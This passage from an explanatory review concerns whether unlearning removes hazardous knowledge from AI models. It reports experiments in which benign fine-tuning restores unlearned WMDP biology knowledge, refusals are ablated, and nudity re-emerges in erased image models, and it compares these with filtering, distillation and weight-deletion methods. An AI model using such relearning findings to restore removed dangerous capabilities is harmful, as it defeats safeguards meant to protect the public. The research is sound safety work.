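A small independent project from August 2026 ran a similar experiment on real language models. It fine-tuned six published versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on school arithmetic problems. Each version had already been trained with a different method to unlearn the knowledge tested by the biology part of WMDP. Two of the methods included ILU, an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

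| Unlearning method | Biology before arithmetic | Biology after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| Learning to say "I don't know" | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

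After training on arithmetic problems, which can't have taught it any biology, the RMU model regained about 92% of the points it had lost. The gradient difference model had been reduced to guessing on general knowledge as well as biology, and both scores rose together. Its low general knowledge score makes it a poor test of selective unlearning. But arithmetic doesn't teach general knowledge either, so even this model seems to have kept much of what it knew, unless it had only relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

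Scores like these can overstate recovery. In a separate test, the researcher removed one direction from the models' internal activity, which raised the biology score to 53.9% for the RMU model and 57.9% for the version with ILU. The researcher then read a sample of the explanations given for newly correct answers. Only 40% of the explanations from RMU, and 47% from RMU with ILU, supported the answer. The others contradicted it, made no sense or were irrelevant.

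Some of that shortfall arose because unlearning had already damaged the models' ability to explain themselves. Even among answers that were correct both before and after the intervention, only 60% to 63% had a supporting explanation. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question was, so its higher score is hard to count as recovered knowledge. The samples were small, and the project did not include a model that had never learned the biology.

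The project also tested whether the models could still answer the questions but were refusing to. Only the version of RMU with ILU allowed a clean test. Switching off its refusals lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve its biology score, so in that model, at least, unlearning did something other than teach it to refuse.

### Suppression first and deeper forgetting later

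Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked at what lies between a model before unlearning and the same model afterwards. They blended the two sets of weights,

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ<sub>original</sub> + t θ<sub>unlearned</sub>,

and tested the blend as *t* went from 0 to 1. For much of the way, it behaved almost like the original. It then stopped reproducing the unwanted text word for word, and only later became worse at answering questions about the content. Cheng and Amiri summarise this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

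The order resembles the one Luo and colleagues found, where a model stopped using its old rules long before it stopped understanding them. But *t* measures position on a straight line between two finished models, and training may not follow that line, so the result does not show what happened first in time. The deeper forgetting was also measured only as a drop in correct answers, which cannot show whether the knowledge was gone at the far end of the line unless the blends are retrained.

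Cheng and Amiri also compared unlearned models with models retrained from scratch without the unwanted text. When two networks work in similar ways, blends of them usually perform about as well as the networks themselves. For most unlearning methods, though not NPO, the forgetting scores changed abruptly at some point as the blend shifted from the unlearned model to the retrained one, even when both models were equally useful for other tasks. Most of the methods had therefore produced models that gave the right answers but worked differently internally from a model that had never learned the material.

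### Making unlearning harder to reverse

Several changes make recovery slower. Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of several models unlearned with NPO, and the averaged model resisted recovery better than a single model when they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that questions in a set to be forgotten often share one form, such as "What is the full name of the author born in ...?", and the model may learn to avoid answering questions of that form. Fine-tuning it on the same kind of question about other authors then brings back the forgotten names. Rewriting the questions in many forms before unlearning greatly reduced this effect, and the model also forgot faster.

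Some of Greenblatt and colleagues' models were slow to recover a skill that was still intact, so slower recovery does not show that less of the knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger also tested a model whose developers had trained it to resist later fine-tuning. After retraining, it answered the held-out questions as well as the original model did after the same retraining.

### Whether a cruder penalty would work

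If careful unlearning leaves knowledge behind, a trainer could train more aggressively and accept the damage to the model's other abilities. The best comparison comes from image generators. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took versions of Stable Diffusion that had been trained with nine methods not to produce nudity, and retrained each one on a few images of it. The table shows four of the nine. The rates are relative to the original model's. The last column measures how far ordinary images are from real photographs. The original model scores 17, and higher numbers mean worse images.

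| Method | Nudity after unlearning | Nudity after retraining | Distance from real images after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 68% | 18 |
| MACE | 9% | 25% | 18 |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 7% | 233 |
| SHS | 0% | 0% | 129 |

EraseDiff and SHS, the two methods that best resisted recovery, also ruined the model's other images. EraseDiff had not completely removed the concept either. When Polowczyk and colleagues used prompts designed to draw it out, the rate at which it appeared rose from 2% to 47% after retraining, compared with a rise from 6% to 9% for SHS. Without a control model, we can't tell how much of any increase the model learned from the retraining images. Of these methods, SHS came closest to erasing the concept rather than suppressing it.

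Training a language model to forget facts can badly damage its other knowledge without erasing those facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing. After retraining, accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget was still high. Leaving out the part of the training that protects other knowledge often made no difference.

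These runs were short, however, and a broken model is different from one that trains for a very long time on other things. The slow erosion in Luo and colleagues' experiments happened without a strong push. Nobody has yet taken a large model that has unlearned a skill, trained it on other tasks for many thousands of updates, and compared how fast it relearns the skill with how fast a control does.

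### Leaving the skill out of the weights

The surest way to keep a capability out of a model is never to teach it, as with the AlphaZero network that never saw castling. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods after pretraining could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

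The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model that can search the web might find some of what it never learned. A developer also has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and facts are easier to filter than skills. A developer might be able to remove every document that teaches malware techniques, but the model would still learn the necessary programming skills from ordinary code.

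Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs, and it can be applied to a finished model. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues showed that whether it removes a skill can depend on which network is trained. They first trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Its outputs came to match, but a little fine-tuning brought the old skill back, so the skill had remained in the weights. They then trained a new network with random weights to imitate an unlearned model, and it learned the behaviour without the hidden skill.

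Kodama and colleagues saw the same contrast in their logic networks. They trained a fresh network to imitate the original on everything except the unwanted group. Its encoding was at a distance of about 1 from the original's, which means the two were unrelated. Retraining the fresh network on the other groups never brought the missing one back. Retraining it on the missing group alone took 17 passes through the data, compared with 7 for the network that had lost the group through gradient ascent. If the fresh network serves as the never-trained control, gradient ascent left relearning savings of about 59%.

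Starting again with random weights takes almost as much computation as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried partly corrupting an unlearned model's weights with random noise, then training it to imitate the uncorrupted version. Adding more noise removes more of the hidden skill but means the repair takes more computation. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computation.

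Igor Shilov and colleagues later controlled where a model stored knowledge during pretraining. They let text on the unwanted subject change only a reserved set of weights, then deleted those weights. A model trained on Wikipedia and stripped of biology this way needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to recover that knowledge as one treated with RMU. The method also tolerated some mislabelled documents, which a filter would let through.

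Developers of the largest models have begun trying to limit particular skills. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that, while training Claude Opus 4.7, it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's computer-security capabilities. A lower score on hacking tests after such training would not show whether the skill was suppressed or degraded. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic left out training on computer-security tasks. This means nothing from such training has to be removed, but it is a much weaker step than filtering pretraining data, because a model can still learn a good deal about how software fails from large amounts of ordinary code and technical writing.
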